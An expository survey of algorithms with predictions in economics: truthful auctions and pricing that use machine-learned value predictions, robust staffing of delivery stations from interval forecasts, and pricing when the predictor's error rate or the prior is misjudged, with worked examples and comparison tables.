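Lu and colleagues achieve this by choosing the rule for each bidder based only on the other bids. If the others all match their predictions, the seller offers this bidder a price equal to the bidder's predicted value. Otherwise, the seller treats this bidder as the prediction-free auction would. No bidder can therefore influence which rule applies to them. If the rule depended on all the bids, including the bidder's own, a bidder could misreport to trigger the switch to the prediction-free auction.

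The difficulty comes when exactly one prediction is wrong. The bidder whose prediction is wrong gets that prediction as a price, while everyone else faces the prediction-free auction. That auction's guarantee covers total revenue from all bidders and may fail when the auction runs on only some of them. Lu and colleagues therefore use this scheme about 55% of the time and otherwise offer everyone their predicted value. With one wrong prediction, those offers lose at most one bidder's payment. The remaining payments come to at least half of the robustness benchmark, because the benchmark ignores how far the highest value exceeds the second.

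The resulting robustness is about 0.23, compared with 0.41 for the best auction without predictions. Some loss is unavoidable, since Lu and colleagues prove that no fully consistent truthful auction can guarantee more than 1/3. Full consistency is also fragile, because the bid-checking scheme discards all the predictions if two of them are off by a cent. In an error-tolerant version, the seller chooses a factor within which every prediction must fall, and the guaranteed share of the bidders' total value shrinks roughly as one over the logarithm of that factor.

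### Predicting only the highest value

A model may be able to estimate the highest value without identifying who has it. Caragiannis and Kalantzis work out exactly what a seller of one item can then guarantee, for values between 1 and H and auctions that treat bidders alike and sell only to the highest bidder. If û is the predicted highest value, a consistency of c and a robustness of r, both measured against the true highest value and with r no larger than c, are possible exactly when

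c + r·ln max(û, Hr/c) ≤ 1

With one bidder, the left-hand side is the total probability that the seller needs to assign to prices. To guarantee a share r at every value up to û, the seller charges 1 with probability r and spreads further prices between 1 and û with density r/p, which uses a total probability of r + r·ln û. To raise the share to c at û, the seller charges û with an additional probability of c − r. Buyers with higher values pay that price too, so the share stays above r until the value reaches cû/r. If H exceeds cû/r, covering the remaining values takes a further probability of r·ln(Hr/(cû)).

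For H = 100 and a prediction of 10, a consistency of 0.5 allows a robustness of 0.148, compared with 0.178 for the best guarantee without a prediction. The seller gives up about a sixth of the worst-case share and nearly triples the share guaranteed when the prediction is correct. Xu and Lu's deterministic auction with the same consistency has a robustness of only 0.01, even though it uses a prediction for every bidder. Full consistency would require putting all the probability on the price û, which would leave r at zero.

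This auction's guarantee drops from 0.5 to 0.148 as soon as the highest value is slightly below the prediction. Caragiannis and Kalantzis also give a condition for guarantees that decline gradually. In the same example, it allows the seller to guarantee a share of

0.37/(1 + ln η)

when the prediction is off by a factor of η in either direction. That is 0.37 for a correct prediction, 0.22 for one that is off by a factor of 2, and 0.11 for one that is off by a factor of 10.

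When bidders come and go, the seller also has to act before seeing everyone. Balkanski and colleagues assume that values are assigned at random to the bidders' arrival and departure times. With 20 bidders who never overlap and a target consistency of 0.5, their auction records the first five bids without selling. It offers the next ten bidders a price equal to the larger of the predicted highest value and the highest bid so far. It offers the last five a price equal to the highest bid so far.

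If the prediction is correct, the seller collects the highest value when the top bidder is among the middle ten, which happens with probability 0.5. If the prediction is too high, the middle ten all refuse, but their bids still help the seller set the final price. The seller earns the second-highest value if the second-highest bidder is among the first 15 and the top bidder is among the last five. In general, the robustness is (1 − c²)/4 of the second-highest value, which is 0.19 at c = 0.5. Choosing at random between trusting and ignoring the prediction would give a robustness of only 0.125, because the seller would learn nothing from the bidders who refused the predicted price. Balkanski and colleagues prove that their trade-off is the best within a broad family of auctions.

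Bidders who overlap could wait for the lower final price. To remove that incentive, the auction gives the winner the item only when they leave, and charges them the lower price if they could have got it by waiting.

### Predicting one price for everyone

Prasad and colleagues' seller has unlimited copies and only a predicted price, which the seller can learn from past markets. Let v₁ be the highest value, v₂ the second-highest, and so on. A single price that sells to the top k bidders earns at most k·vₖ, so their two benchmarks are:

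- F, used for consistency, is the largest k·vₖ over all k.
- F⁽²⁾, used for robustness, is the largest k·vₖ with k at least 2.

With two bidders who have values of 10 and 4, F is 10 and F⁽²⁾ is 8.

Prasad and colleagues prove that every truthful auction satisfies

c + λr ≤ 1

where 1/λ is the largest share of F⁽²⁾ that a truthful auction can guarantee without a prediction. For two bidders λ is 2, for three it is about 2.17, and it rises towards 2.42 as the number of bidders grows.

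For two bidders, the proof gives each bidder a pricing budget of 1. Suppose the predicted price is a very large number H. Weight each bidder's possible values by 1/z² from 1 up to H/2, and put an additional weight of 1/H on the value H. The price a bidder faces may depend on the rival's bid but not on their own, so the weighted revenue from each bidder is at most 1, and the total is at most 2. The two guarantees compete for this total:

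- If both values are at most H/2, robustness requires revenue of at least r × F⁽²⁾, and F⁽²⁾ is twice the lower value. Summed over all such pairs with their weights, F⁽²⁾ approaches 4 as H grows, so robustness uses up 4r.
- If one value is H and the other is at most H/2, the prediction is correct and consistency requires revenue of at least cH. The weight on H is 1/H, so this uses up c for each bidder who might have the high value, or 2c in all.

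Together these give 4r + 2c ≤ 2, which is c + 2r ≤ 1.

A seller can reach this limit by offering everyone the predicted price with probability c and otherwise running the best prediction-free auction. For two bidders, that auction offers each the other's bid as a price, so the higher bidder buys at the lower bidder's value. Using the predicted price half the time gives c = 1/2 and r = 1/4. If the bidders' values are 10 and 4, a seller who ignores the prediction earns 4. A seller who uses it half the time earns 7 on average if the predicted price is 10, but only 2 if it is 11.

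If bidding truthfully must be the best strategy whatever bidders know, a more elaborate auction cannot improve one guarantee without weakening the other. Hiding the prediction from bidders makes other designs possible.

### Paying for tolerance of ordinary errors

An auction that reaches the limit has no budget left for predictions that are slightly too high. Prasad and colleagues extend their condition to

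c + λr + ∫ρ(s) ds ≤ 1

where ρ(s) is the share of F guaranteed when the predicted price is too high by a factor of eˢ, and the integral runs over all s above zero. To earn anything after such an overestimate, the seller must sometimes offer a price lower than the prediction by at least that factor, and each of these discounts takes probability away from the other guarantees.

For example, guaranteeing a share of 0.2 against every overestimate up to a factor of 2 uses 0.2 × ln 2, or about 0.14, of the budget. With two bidders and a consistency of 0.5, this lowers the robustness from 0.25 to 0.18. Covering underestimates uses no more of the budget, because everyone who would have accepted the best price also accepts a lower one.

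A seller can also draw the price uniformly between zero and the predicted price. With two bidders and a robustness of 1/4, this guarantees at least 0.25/η of F when the prediction is off by a factor of η in either direction. No truthful auction with that robustness can achieve a guarantee of this form with a constant above 0.25. Tolerating ordinary errors this way halves the consistency, from 0.5 to 0.25.

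### Using side information of any kind

In *Bicriteria Multidimensional Mechanism Design with Side Information*, Balcan, Prasad and Sandholm (2023) consider tolerance more important than the two extreme guarantees, which they describe as trivial to achieve and too sensitive to small errors. Their mechanism accepts almost any statement about the participants' types. For instance, a homeowners' association might estimate that a family would contribute at least $300 to a swimming pool within a block of its house. The mechanism is designed to achieve both high revenue and high welfare (the total value that participants get from the outcome).

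Balcan and colleagues start from the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which extends the second-price auction to more complex choices. The mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total value and charges each participant for the loss their presence causes the others. Balcan and colleagues raise this charge by comparing each participant with their *weakest type*, the type consistent with the side information that would add least to total value.

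For a single item, the statement "this bidder's value is at least 6" works like a reserve of 6. If the bidder's value is 10 and the only rival bids 4, the reserve raises the payment from 4 to 6. But if the bidder's value is 5, the reserve would lose the sale. The mechanism therefore weakens the statement by a random amount, for example to "at least 3" or "at least 1.5".

If the statements are true, the mechanism achieves the highest possible welfare. Its revenue is close to that welfare when the statements are also informative and the seller has tuned the mechanism well, and it declines gradually as the statements get worse. The mechanism's generality weakens its guarantee in simpler markets. Lu and colleagues calculate that, with unlimited copies, it guarantees only a share of order 1/log H of the benchmark, even when predictions are correct. They add that its robustness benchmark, the revenue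 of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, is zero in such markets, because one buyer's copy takes nothing away from other buyers.

### Knowing who values the item most

In some allocation problems, whatever people give up to win is wasted. A city that makes applicants for a subsidised flat queue or fill in forms learns how much they want it, but nobody benefits from the time they spend. *Knowing Who, Not How Much* (Goldner, Mohan and Tsilivis, 2026) studies how to maximise consumer utility, the winner's value minus whatever the winner gives up. If two people value a flat at 10 and 9, a second-price auction with bids in waiting time leaves the winner with a utility of 1, while a coin toss leaves 9.5 on average.

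Goldner and colleagues measure consistency against the highest value and robustness against the best lottery, in which the planner sets a cost and draws the winner at random from everyone willing to bear it. Without a prediction, no truthful mechanism for n people can guarantee more than a share of order 1/log n of the highest value. They prove that this limit still holds when the planner is told the highest value exactly.

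The proof uses values drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1 and capped at half the natural logarithm of n, the number of people. With 10,000 people, the cap is 4.6 and about 100 people reach it. The planner can be almost certain that the highest value is 4.6, so a prediction of that number adds almost nothing. Setting a cost reduces the number of people who want to take part, but those who remain value the item, on average, at no more than 1 above the cost. A lottery among them therefore leaves the winner with an average net benefit of at most about 1, compared with a possible 4.6, and the gap widens as n grows.

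The problem is solved if the model instead predicts, as each person arrives, only whether that person has the highest value. When the predictions are right, the planner can give that person the item for free and lose nothing. Choosing at random between this policy and a mechanism that uses no predictions achieves both a fixed consistency and a fixed robustness.

Goldner and colleagues also design deterministic versions, arguing that people dislike random rules, but these do not beat the random mixture. Their best deterministic design reaches a consistency of about 0.18, with a proven robustness of only about 1/2,500 of the best lottery. The true robustness may be much higher, since they did not try to optimise the constants, but so far the guarantee is too small to reassure a real planner.

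### What the guarantees cost when the prediction is good

The table compares the revenue results. The two rows that measure robustness against the highest value assume values between 1 and 100, and the random auction in the third row has a predicted highest value of 10.

| What the model predicts | If correct | However wrong | Without a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value; one item, deterministic | 0.50 of highest value | 0.01 of highest value | 0.01 |
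| Every value; unlimited copies | all of total value | 0.23 of F⁽²⁾ | 0.41 |
| Highest value; one item, random | 0.50 of highest value | 0.15 of highest value | 0.18 |
| Highest value; bidders arrive over time | 0.50 of highest value | 0.19 of second-highest | 0.25 |
| Best single price; two bidders, unlimited copies | 0.50 of F | 0.25 of F⁽²⁾ | 0.50 |

A prediction for every bidder is most useful when the seller can test it. A seller with unlimited copies can use the other bids to check whether the model is reliable before setting each bidder's price, so the seller loses no revenue by guarding against bad predictions when the predictions are exactly right. A seller with only a single predicted price can check much less, and has to divide the probability between trusting the prediction and ignoring it. A prediction's level of detail matters less than whether it includes the fact the seller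 or planner lacks. In the problem of the subsidised flat, a planner who knows everyone's values but not whose they are still cannot guarantee a fixed share of the highest value, but can do so with a correct prediction of who values the flat most.

A Bayesian would object that none of these figures reflects how likely the predictor is to fail. Leaving this out can greatly reduce revenue. Dividing values between 1 and 100 by 100 puts them between 0.01 and 1, almost the range of the uniform buyer. Caragiannis and Kalantzis's auction with a consistency of 0.5 collects half the value when the prediction is correct, so it earns 0.25 on average with a perfect predictor. A seller with no predictor who knows the prior earns the same by charging 1/2. If the hallucination probability is γ = 0.2, the auction earns about 0.22 with a robustness of 0.089, which it can guarantee for every prediction, while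 the best Bayesian price earns 0.435.

The Bayesian seller's 0.435 depends on knowing both the prior and γ. If every buyer's value were 0.4, a price of 1/2 would earn nothing, while the worst-case auction would still earn at least 0.036 on average. That amount is small, and it is an average over the seller's random choices, so a seller with only one item could still earn nothing.

A designer can also combine the two approaches by maximising average performance subject to a fixed guarantee. Xu and Lu do this for errors distributed uniformly between 1 and the tolerance t. They show that, unless t is large relative to the range of values, their auction achieves the best possible expected ratio of highest value to revenue among deterministic truthful auctions with the same consistency. However, they average only over the size of the error and still assume the least favourable values.

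How often a seller should trust a predicted price also depends on what the seller believes about γ. In the example with values of 10 and 4, suppose that wrong predictions are always too high. Always trusting the prediction earns 10(1 − γ) on average and always ignoring it earns 4, so a seller who knows γ should always trust it if γ is below 0.6 and never if γ is above 0.6. Trusting it half the time makes sense only for a seller who doesn't know whether γ is above or below 0.6.

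## Bounded errors without probabilities: staffing delivery stations

A designer who doesn't know γ may still have past forecasts that show how far off a predictor gets a month, a week or a day ahead, even if there are too few of them to estimate how likely each error is. In *Robust Dynamic Staffing with Predictions*, Feng, Manshadi and colleagues (2025) work out the best policy for a planner who knows how large the errors can be but not their probabilities. They developed it with Amazon's last-mile operation, which sorts packages at local delivery stations and takes them to customers' homes.

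The planner does not know how many workers a station will need on a given day. Nobody has private information about this number, so nobody can misreport it, and the planner does not need a truthful mechanism. The case matters because it models prediction errors as chosen by an adversary within limits that the planner has measured.

### Hiring early or hiring late

A station starts lining up workers a few weeks ahead. At that point plenty of people are available, but the demand forecast is imprecise. Later the forecast improves, but full-time staff already have their schedules and gig workers are less likely to accept a shift at short notice. Hiring early risks paying people who have nothing to do, and hiring late risks overtime and delayed packages.

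Auad, Fillebeen and colleagues describe the same trade-off from inside Amazon in *Balancing Flex and Non-Flex Labor to Reliably Meet On-Demand Capacity*. Full-time staff at its delivery stations work the same shifts every week, while managers post flexible shifts between three weeks and one day ahead. In 2024, the average weekly increase in volume at US stations was 7%, and the average decrease was 8%. Auad and colleagues estimate that a station with only full-time staff would have to overstaff by 8% to 15% to absorb such swings.

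Feng and colleagues give several reasons for not treating this as a Bayesian problem. To decide whether to wait for tomorrow's forecast, a Bayesian planner needs a distribution for demand and must also know how likely each possible forecast is and how it would change the odds for later forecasts. Amazon combines several opaque forecasting models, and it may be impossible to specify an accurate joint probability model for them. Any such model would also tie the hiring policy to one set of forecasters. Even with such a model, finding the best policy is slow because the number of situations to plan for multiplies with each extra day.

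The computing argument is the weakest of these for short horizons, since Feng and colleagues themselves solved a five-day version exactly in about an hour. The lack of a reliable description of how the forecasts evolve is harder to overcome.

### Forecasts as intervals

On each hiring day the planner sees an interval that contains the true demand. The planner knows in advance how wide the interval can be on each day, and what share of the workers will still be available. Within those limits, an adversary picks the intervals and the final demand. Hires are final. The planner pays a fixed amount for each surplus worker or for each missing one, and wants the lowest worst-case cost. (Consistency and robustness would not help here, because a planner who knew the demand from the start could usually match it at no cost, and no positive cost is a finite multiple of zero.)

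Feng and colleagues argue that planners can estimate the widths from the amount of data behind each forecast. Under standard statistical bounds, halving the width takes four times as much data, while cutting the chance of a miss from 5% to 0.25% takes only twice as much.

Suppose a station will need between 40 and 100 workers and has three rounds of hiring. Its forecast is an interval at most 40 wide in the first round, at most 20 wide in the second, and exact in the third. All 124 people in its pool are available in the first round, half in the second and a quarter in the third. Each surplus or missing worker costs 1.

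If the station waits for the exact forecast, it can hire only 31 people, which is 69 too few if demand is 100. If it does all its hiring in the first round, aiming for the middle of the interval, it can end up with 20 workers too many or too few.

With a single pool, the optimal policy is to hire as many people as possible in each round while keeping the total at or below the lower end of the interval plus a fixed allowance, a. Demand cannot be below the lower end, so the surplus never exceeds a. Within that limit, hiring sooner is at least as good as hiring later because it uses up less of the pool. Each person hired in the third round uses up four people from the original pool, since three of every four have left by then.

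To find a, suppose the forecasts stay as high as they can: 60–100, then 80–100, then 100. The station hires 60 + a people in the first round and 20 in the second, which together use up 100 + a of the original pool. A quarter of the other 24 − a are still available in the third round. Total hires are therefore

80 + a + (24 − a)/4 = 86 + 0.75a

and the shortage is 14 − 0.75a. Raising the allowance reduces this shortage but permits a larger surplus in other cases. The two are equal at a = 8.

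| Forecasts in the three rounds | Hires | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–100, 60–80, 60 | 68 + 0 + 0 = 68 | 60 | 8 too many |
| 60–100, 80–100, 80 | 68 + 20 + 0 = 88 | 80 | 8 too many |
| 60–100, 80–100, 100 | 68 + 20 + 4 = 92 | 100 | 8 too few |

No policy has a worst-case cost below 8. A policy with a lower worst-case cost would have to hire fewer than 68 people in the first round and fewer than 88 in the first two rounds combined, but more than 92 in all. Postponing so many hires would require a pool of more than 124 people.

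With a pool of 180, the allowance would be zero and the station could always match demand exactly. With a pool of 75, the station would hire everyone in the first round after a forecast of 60–100.

A planner who knew the probabilities could do better on average. Suppose the forecasts follow the third row of the table 80% of the time and each of the other two rows 10% of the time. The best plan is to hire 76 people in the first round and another 24 if the second forecast is still high. This costs 3.6 on average, compared with 8 for the worst-case policy. But it leaves 20 surplus workers when demand is 80, so it would do badly if that case were much more common than the planner thought.

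### Why the worst forecasts start high and drop once

In every row of the table, the forecasts start high and then drop once or not at all. Feng and colleagues prove that an adversary gains nothing from more complicated sequences. After a high forecast, the planner hires people who cannot be dismissed later and uses up the pool while the intervals are still wide. An adversary who started with a low forecast would lose this advantage, because every interval contains the true demand, so a low upper end permanently rules out high demand and limits the possible shortage.

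Until the drop comes, the planner cannot tell when it will happen or whether it will happen at all, so the hires must be the same in every case. A single list of planned hires, with one number per pool per day, is therefore enough to describe a policy against this adversary. A linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly, finds the list with the lowest worst-case cost W. It has three kinds of constraint:

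- For each pool, divide each day's planned hires by the share of the pool still available that day. The results must add up to no more than the size of the pool.
- By each day, total hires may exceed the highest lower end that the forecasts could have reached by at most W divided by the cost of a surplus worker.
- Total hires over all days may fall short of the highest possible demand by at most W divided by the cost of a missing worker.

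With two pools and 14 days, the program has 28 planned hires and 17 constraints.

Real forecasts seldom follow the worst-case pattern, so the planner has to adapt the list. The planner can keep total hires below the plan by the amount the forecast's upper end has fallen, or solve the linear program again each day using the current forecast and the workers hired so far. Feng and colleagues prove that both methods keep the cost at or below W whatever the forecasts are.

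All three methods are optimal in the worst case, but they can perform very differently on milder forecasts. Suppose the forecasts in the example are 60–100, 70–90 and 75. Under the allowance rule, the station hires 68, 10 and 5 people, for a surplus of 8. It hires in the last round even though it already has more people than it needs. Adjusting the plan gives hires of 68 and 10, for a surplus of 3. Solving the program again each round gives hires of 68, 6.7 and 0.3, which match demand exactly. The model allows fractions because it is meant for large workforces.

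The approach also covers several stations that share pools, and hires that the planner can reverse for a fee. When hires are reversible, the adversary can gain by switching more than once, and the computation grows quickly with the number of times the fee changes. The model treats all workers as equally productive, but Auad and colleagues estimate that new staff may start up to 25% less productive than experienced ones and take four to eight weeks to catch up.

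### Simulations against Bayesian policies

Feng and colleagues tested their policies on synthetic data. In the main test, demand builds up over 14 days in random daily amounts, to an average total of 17.5 units, where a unit stands for a large number of workers. The planner sees each day's amount as it arrives, along with one random sample of what the remaining days might bring. The two pools, full-time staff and gig workers, have 20 units each. Full-time staff are available only for the first four days. Half the gig workers have gone by day 9, and fewer than 1% remain on day 14. A shorter test has five days and pools of 5 units. In both tests, each unit of surplus or missing workers costs 1.

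The comparison includes two kinds of Bayesian method. The first plans ahead by solving a Markov decision process, which gives the best number of workers to hire in each possible situation. One version uses the true probabilities and another estimates them from the samples, and both round quantities to a grid. The second is a simple heuristic that hires each day as if it were the last chance to hire. A non-Bayesian heuristic does the same but aims for the middle of the interval. The table gives average costs over 100 simulated runs.

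| Policy | 14 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| Linear program, solved again each day | 1.62 | 1.00 |
| Linear program, solved once | 2.04 | 1.15 |
| Bayesian, true probabilities | not computed | 0.74 |
| Bayesian, estimated probabilities, fine grid | 1.71 | 0.89 |
| Bayesian, estimated probabilities, coarse grid | 2.05 | not tested |
| Heuristic, middle of the interval | 2.78 | 1.55 |
| Heuristic, Bayesian | 3.63 | 1.86 |

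The heuristics do badly because they ignore the better forecasts still to come. The one that uses intervals and the Bayesian one both have this fault, so beating them by a large margin is little evidence of whether a planner needs probabilities.

In the 14-day test, solving the linear program every day costs about 5% less than the best Bayesian policy that Feng and colleagues could compute. It takes 0.6 seconds, while the Bayesian policy takes more than three hours. But the 5% difference over 100 runs could be chance, and the Bayesian policy is well short of the Bayesian optimum because it estimates its probabilities from one sample on the first day, two on the second, and so on.

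The five-day test is more informative because it includes a policy that knows the true probabilities. The linear program costs 36% more than that policy and 13% more than the one with estimated probabilities. Its advantage is speed. It takes 0.1 seconds, compared with 59 minutes for the policy with true probabilities and 32 seconds for the one with estimated probabilities. A station planning a few days ahead might reasonably choose the Bayesian policy if it trusted its probabilities.

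The tests also favour the linear program because Feng and colleagues set the interval widths using the true random process, so that each interval contains the demand 95% of the time. A real planner would have to estimate those widths, just as the Bayesian planner has to estimate probabilities.

In a second experiment, the forecasts come from three machine-learning models trained on 200 simulated histories. With the best mix of models for each policy, the daily linear program costs 0.55 over 14 days and the Bayesian heuristic costs 2.76. The heuristic assumes a bell-shaped distribution around the forecast, but because surplus and missing workers cost the same, its best target is the forecast itself, whatever the spread. It therefore makes no real use of probabilities. Feng and colleagues did not compute a forward-looking Bayesian policy for this experiment.

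Some field evidence comes from hospitals. In *Multilocation, Dynamic Staff Planning for a Healthcare System*, Rath, Rajaram and colleagues also plan for the worst case within limits estimated from past data, here to staff anaesthetists at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. They estimate savings of 12% a year over existing practice. INFORMS's *New Research Finds Data-Driven Staffing Model Delivers Major Cost Savings* (2026) puts the savings at more than $800,000 a year across 11 hospitals. The comparison supports worst-case planning as a practical method, but doesn't show how a good Bayesian policy would have done.

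### When an interval misses the true demand

If each interval has a 5% chance of missing, the chance that all 14 are right could be as low as 30%. The worst-case guarantee therefore covers little of the 14-day test, although the policies did well in it.

Feng and colleagues bound the extra cost when prediction intervals are occasionally wrong. If the planner cannot tell when an interval is wrong, the extra expected cost is at most proportional to the number of days times the chance of a wrong interval. In the three-round example, a 1% chance per round adds at most 3 to the guaranteed cost of 8. If the planner can spot a wrong interval before hiring, it can hire nobody that round and then continue as if the earlier hires had gone to plan. The extra cost is then less than 1.

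Demand may also drift after a forecast, for instance because of an unexpected rush of orders. The planner can allow for this by widening the intervals. If demand could end up 5 workers outside the second interval in either direction, the guaranteed cost rises from 8 to about 10.9.

Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, build the chance of a miss, α, into the decision itself. They show that the worst expected loss from an action is

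worst loss inside the interval + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside)

whenever the loss outside is larger. Take a station with one round of hiring, an interval of 60–100, a 5% chance of a miss, and a possible demand of up to 200. Hiring 80 people gives a worst expected loss of 20 + 0.05 × (120 − 20) = 25. Each extra hire adds 0.95 to this through a larger possible surplus and saves only 0.05, so the station should still hire 80. Hiring more would pay only if each extra worker reduced the loss from extreme demand by more than 19 times the cost of a surplus worker.

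*Online Algorithms with Uncertainty-Quantified Predictions* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to guarantees stated as multiples of the lowest possible cost. It weights consistency and robustness by the chances that the interval is right or wrong, as the town council could when choosing its confidence setting c.

All these methods depend on knowing how often intervals miss. Conformal prediction is a common way to control this rate. It uses a model's errors on past cases to set intervals that contain the true value with a chosen probability. It needs no model of how the errors are distributed, but it assumes that new cases resemble past ones. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) warns that the intervals may contain the true value less often than intended when decisions are made in sequence as new data arrive. *Algorithms with Calibrated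 Machine Learning Predictions* (2025) says that calibrated probabilities, which match how often events happen, can be more useful than conformal intervals when the predicted quantity varies a lot.

Feng and colleagues designed their policy mainly for peak days, when a burst of demand calls for separate planning. Those days are also the least like the past. At the stations Auad and colleagues studied, holiday-season volumes are more than double those in the first half of the year, so intervals fitted to ordinary weeks could easily be too narrow when they matter most.

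## When the assumed error rate or prior is itself wrong

A Bayesian seller's assumptions can go out of date, just as demand forecasts fitted to ordinary weeks may fail in the holiday season. The best price after a prediction depends on the hallucination probability γ and the prior, both of which the seller has to estimate. Worst-case designers count this among the main reasons to avoid Bayesian methods. The strength of their objection depends on how much revenue the seller loses when an estimate is wrong, and that loss differs for γ and the prior.

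### Pricing with the wrong γ

For the uniform buyer, if each prediction is either exact or a hallucination, a seller who believes that γ is 0.7 when it is 0.8 earns 0.268 on average instead of 0.270. The loss is small because the mistake moves the thresholds and the cap only slightly, and near those points the seller is almost indifferent between the alternatives.

Larger mistakes about γ reduce revenue more. A seller who believes γ is 0.2 when it is 0.8 earns 0.242, which is 10% below the best possible revenue and less than the 0.250 the seller would earn by ignoring the predictor. A seller who believes γ is 0.8 when it is 0.2 earns 16% less than the best possible revenue.

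Lobel and colleagues work out what a seller should charge if they know the prior but know nothing about γ. They measure each price by its regret, the revenue it loses compared with the best price for a seller who knew γ. For each prediction, they choose the price that minimizes the largest regret over all γ from 0 to 1.

For the uniform buyer, only the two extreme values of γ matter. The revenue from a fixed price changes along a straight line as γ rises, and the best achievable revenue is the highest of many such lines, so the gap between the two is widest at one end. The seller therefore has two possible losses to weigh after a prediction s:

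- If the prediction is right, a price p at or below s loses s − p, and a price above s loses the whole of s.
- If it is a hallucination, the price earns p(1 − p) instead of 1/4, a loss of (p − 1/2)².

When s is above 1/2, raising the price from 1/2 towards s shrinks the loss from a correct prediction and increases the loss from a hallucination. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

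s − p = (p − 1/2)², which gives p = √(s − 1/4).

When s is below 1/2, the seller has only two sensible choices. Charging s loses nothing if the prediction is right and (1/2 − s)² if it is a hallucination. Charging 1/2 loses s if the prediction is right and nothing otherwise. The two worst cases are equal at s = 1 − √3/2, or about 0.134. The full rule is

- charge 1/2 for predictions up to 0.134,
- charge the prediction from 0.134 to 1/2,
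- charge √(s − 1/4) for higher predictions.

After a prediction of 0.9, for example, the seller charges 0.806 and loses at most 0.094, whatever γ is.

### Why the cap rises and the highest predictions lose their special treatment

A seller who knows that γ is 0.8 caps the price at 0.625, no matter how high the prediction is. A seller who minimises regret cannot use one cap for all high predictions, because a price of 0.625 gives up 0.075 in revenue if a prediction of 0.7 is right, but 0.375 if a prediction of 1 is right. The cap therefore rises with the prediction, though more slowly, and reaches 0.866 at a prediction of 1.

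The fourth regime, in which the seller again follows the highest predictions, disappears when γ is unknown. A seller who knows γ can weight the loss from a hallucination by its probability, but one who does not must allow for every prediction being a hallucination. With the Beta(1,2) prior and a prediction of 0.95, a seller who knows that γ is 0.77 charges 0.95, while a seller who does not know γ minimises regret by charging about 0.83.

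### Why assuming γ = 1/2 works well

The table gives the uniform seller's average revenue over all predictions. Each column is a true value of γ.

| Pricing rule | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule for the true γ | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.342 | 0.270 | 0.250 |
| Assumes γ = 0.2 | 0.499 | 0.435 | 0.338 | 0.242 | 0.178 |
| Assumes γ = 0.5 | 0.491 | 0.431 | 0.342 | 0.252 | 0.192 |
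| Assumes γ = 0.8 | 0.398 | 0.366 | 0.318 | 0.270 | 0.238 |
| Minimises worst regret | 0.466 | 0.414 | 0.337 | 0.260 | 0.208 |

Lobel and colleagues recommend the rule for γ = 1/2 as a simple default because its regret stays fairly low across the whole range. They prove that, for log-concave priors, this rule starts following predictions at the same point as the regret-minimising rule. For the uniform buyer, the two rules are identical for all predictions up to 1/2. Above that, the default follows every prediction, so it earns more than the regret-minimising rule if the predictor is good and less if it is bad.

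A Bayesian seller can reach the same default in another way. Revenue from any price is linear in γ, so a seller who is unsure about γ but has a probability distribution over it only needs to state its average to price a single sale. If every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely, that average is 1/2.

The regret-minimising rule is also more cautious than many sellers need. It protects each prediction separately, as if γ could be 0 for one prediction and 1 for the next. If γ is the same for all predictions and the seller cares about average revenue, the ordinary rule for γ = 0.63 loses at most about 0.037, compared with 0.042 for the regret-minimising rule and 0.058 for the default.

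All these rules assume that a prediction is exact unless it is a hallucination. If predictions also contain measurement noise, the seller still needs a buffer wherever a rule follows the prediction.

### When a small error in the prior causes a large loss

Suppose the seller believes that values are uniform between 0 and 1, but they are really uniform between 0 and 0.9. Without a predictor, the seller charges 0.50 instead of the ideal 0.45 and earns 0.222 instead of 0.225. The mistake reduces revenue by only about 1%, even though the prior places a tenth of buyers above 0.9, where there are none.

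Some much smaller errors lose far more revenue. *Safety-Performance Frontiers in Data-Driven Monopoly Pricing* (Yiheng Feng, 2026) gives an example in which past records show that 40% of customers value an item at 0.5 and 60% value it at 1. The best price is 1, which earns 0.6 per customer. Then a fifth of all customers come to value the item at 0.95 instead of 1. The average value drops by only 0.01, but a price of 1 now earns 0.40, while 0.95 would earn 0.57.

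A small shift in buyers' values moves few of them below the price when values are spread out, but it can move many when values are bunched just above the price.

Researchers measure how wrong a prior is in two ways. The *Kolmogorov distance* is the largest gap, at any value, between the assumed and true shares of buyers below that value. The *Wasserstein distance* is the average amount by which buyers' values would have to move to turn the assumed distribution into the true one. In Feng's example, the Kolmogorov distance is 0.2 and the Wasserstein distance is 0.01.

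The seller loses little if the Kolmogorov distance is small. If the distance is ε and values are at most 1, the seller misjudges the revenue from any price by at most ε. The price that looks best may earn up to ε less than expected, and the true best price up to ε more, so the seller loses at most 2ε. Besbes, Ma and Mouchtaki (2022), in *Beyond IID*, obtain a guarantee of this kind for a seller who charges the price that would have earned the most on past data. Their method gives no such guarantee for the Wasserstein distance.

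A seller who follows a prediction is more exposed to small shifts in the distribution of buyers' values than one who relies on a smooth prior, because the prediction concentrates much of the probability at exactly the price the seller charges.

### Discounts as protection against a wrong prior

Hart and Nisan (2025), in *The Root of Revenue Continuity*, start with a seller who charges $1 for a good that the buyer values at $1.01. If the value falls to $0.99, revenue drops from $1 to nothing. At a price of $0.98, the good would still sell after any change of up to two cents in the buyer's value, and the seller would earn only two cents less than the original $1.

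They prove that a uniform percentage discount gives similar protection for any distribution of values. If a mechanism earns at most M under the assumed distribution, and the true distribution is within a Wasserstein distance of δ from it, a discount of √(δ/M) limits the loss to 2√(Mδ). For the seller in Feng's example, with M = 0.6 and δ = 0.01, the discount is 13% and the loss is at most 0.155. That bound is large, but without the discount, a shift of the same size could lower everyone in the top group to just over 0.98, and the seller would sell nothing at a price of 1.

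Bergemann and Schlag (2011), in *Robust monopoly pricing*, likewise assume that true demand lies near a model distribution. They find that a seller who maximises worst-case revenue and one who minimises worst-case regret should both charge less than they would if they were sure of the model. In an earlier version of the same title, they also find that the revenue maximiser should set one fixed price and the regret minimiser should set a random one.

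Randomising would help Lobel and colleagues' seller too. At a prediction of 0.134, charging either 0.134 or 0.5 risks a loss of 0.134. Choosing between them by a fair coin toss halves the worst expected loss to 0.067. Unlike doubts about demand, doubts about γ do not always lower the price. After a prediction of 0.9, a seller who doesn't know γ charges 0.806, more than the best price at γ = 0.8, which is 0.625.

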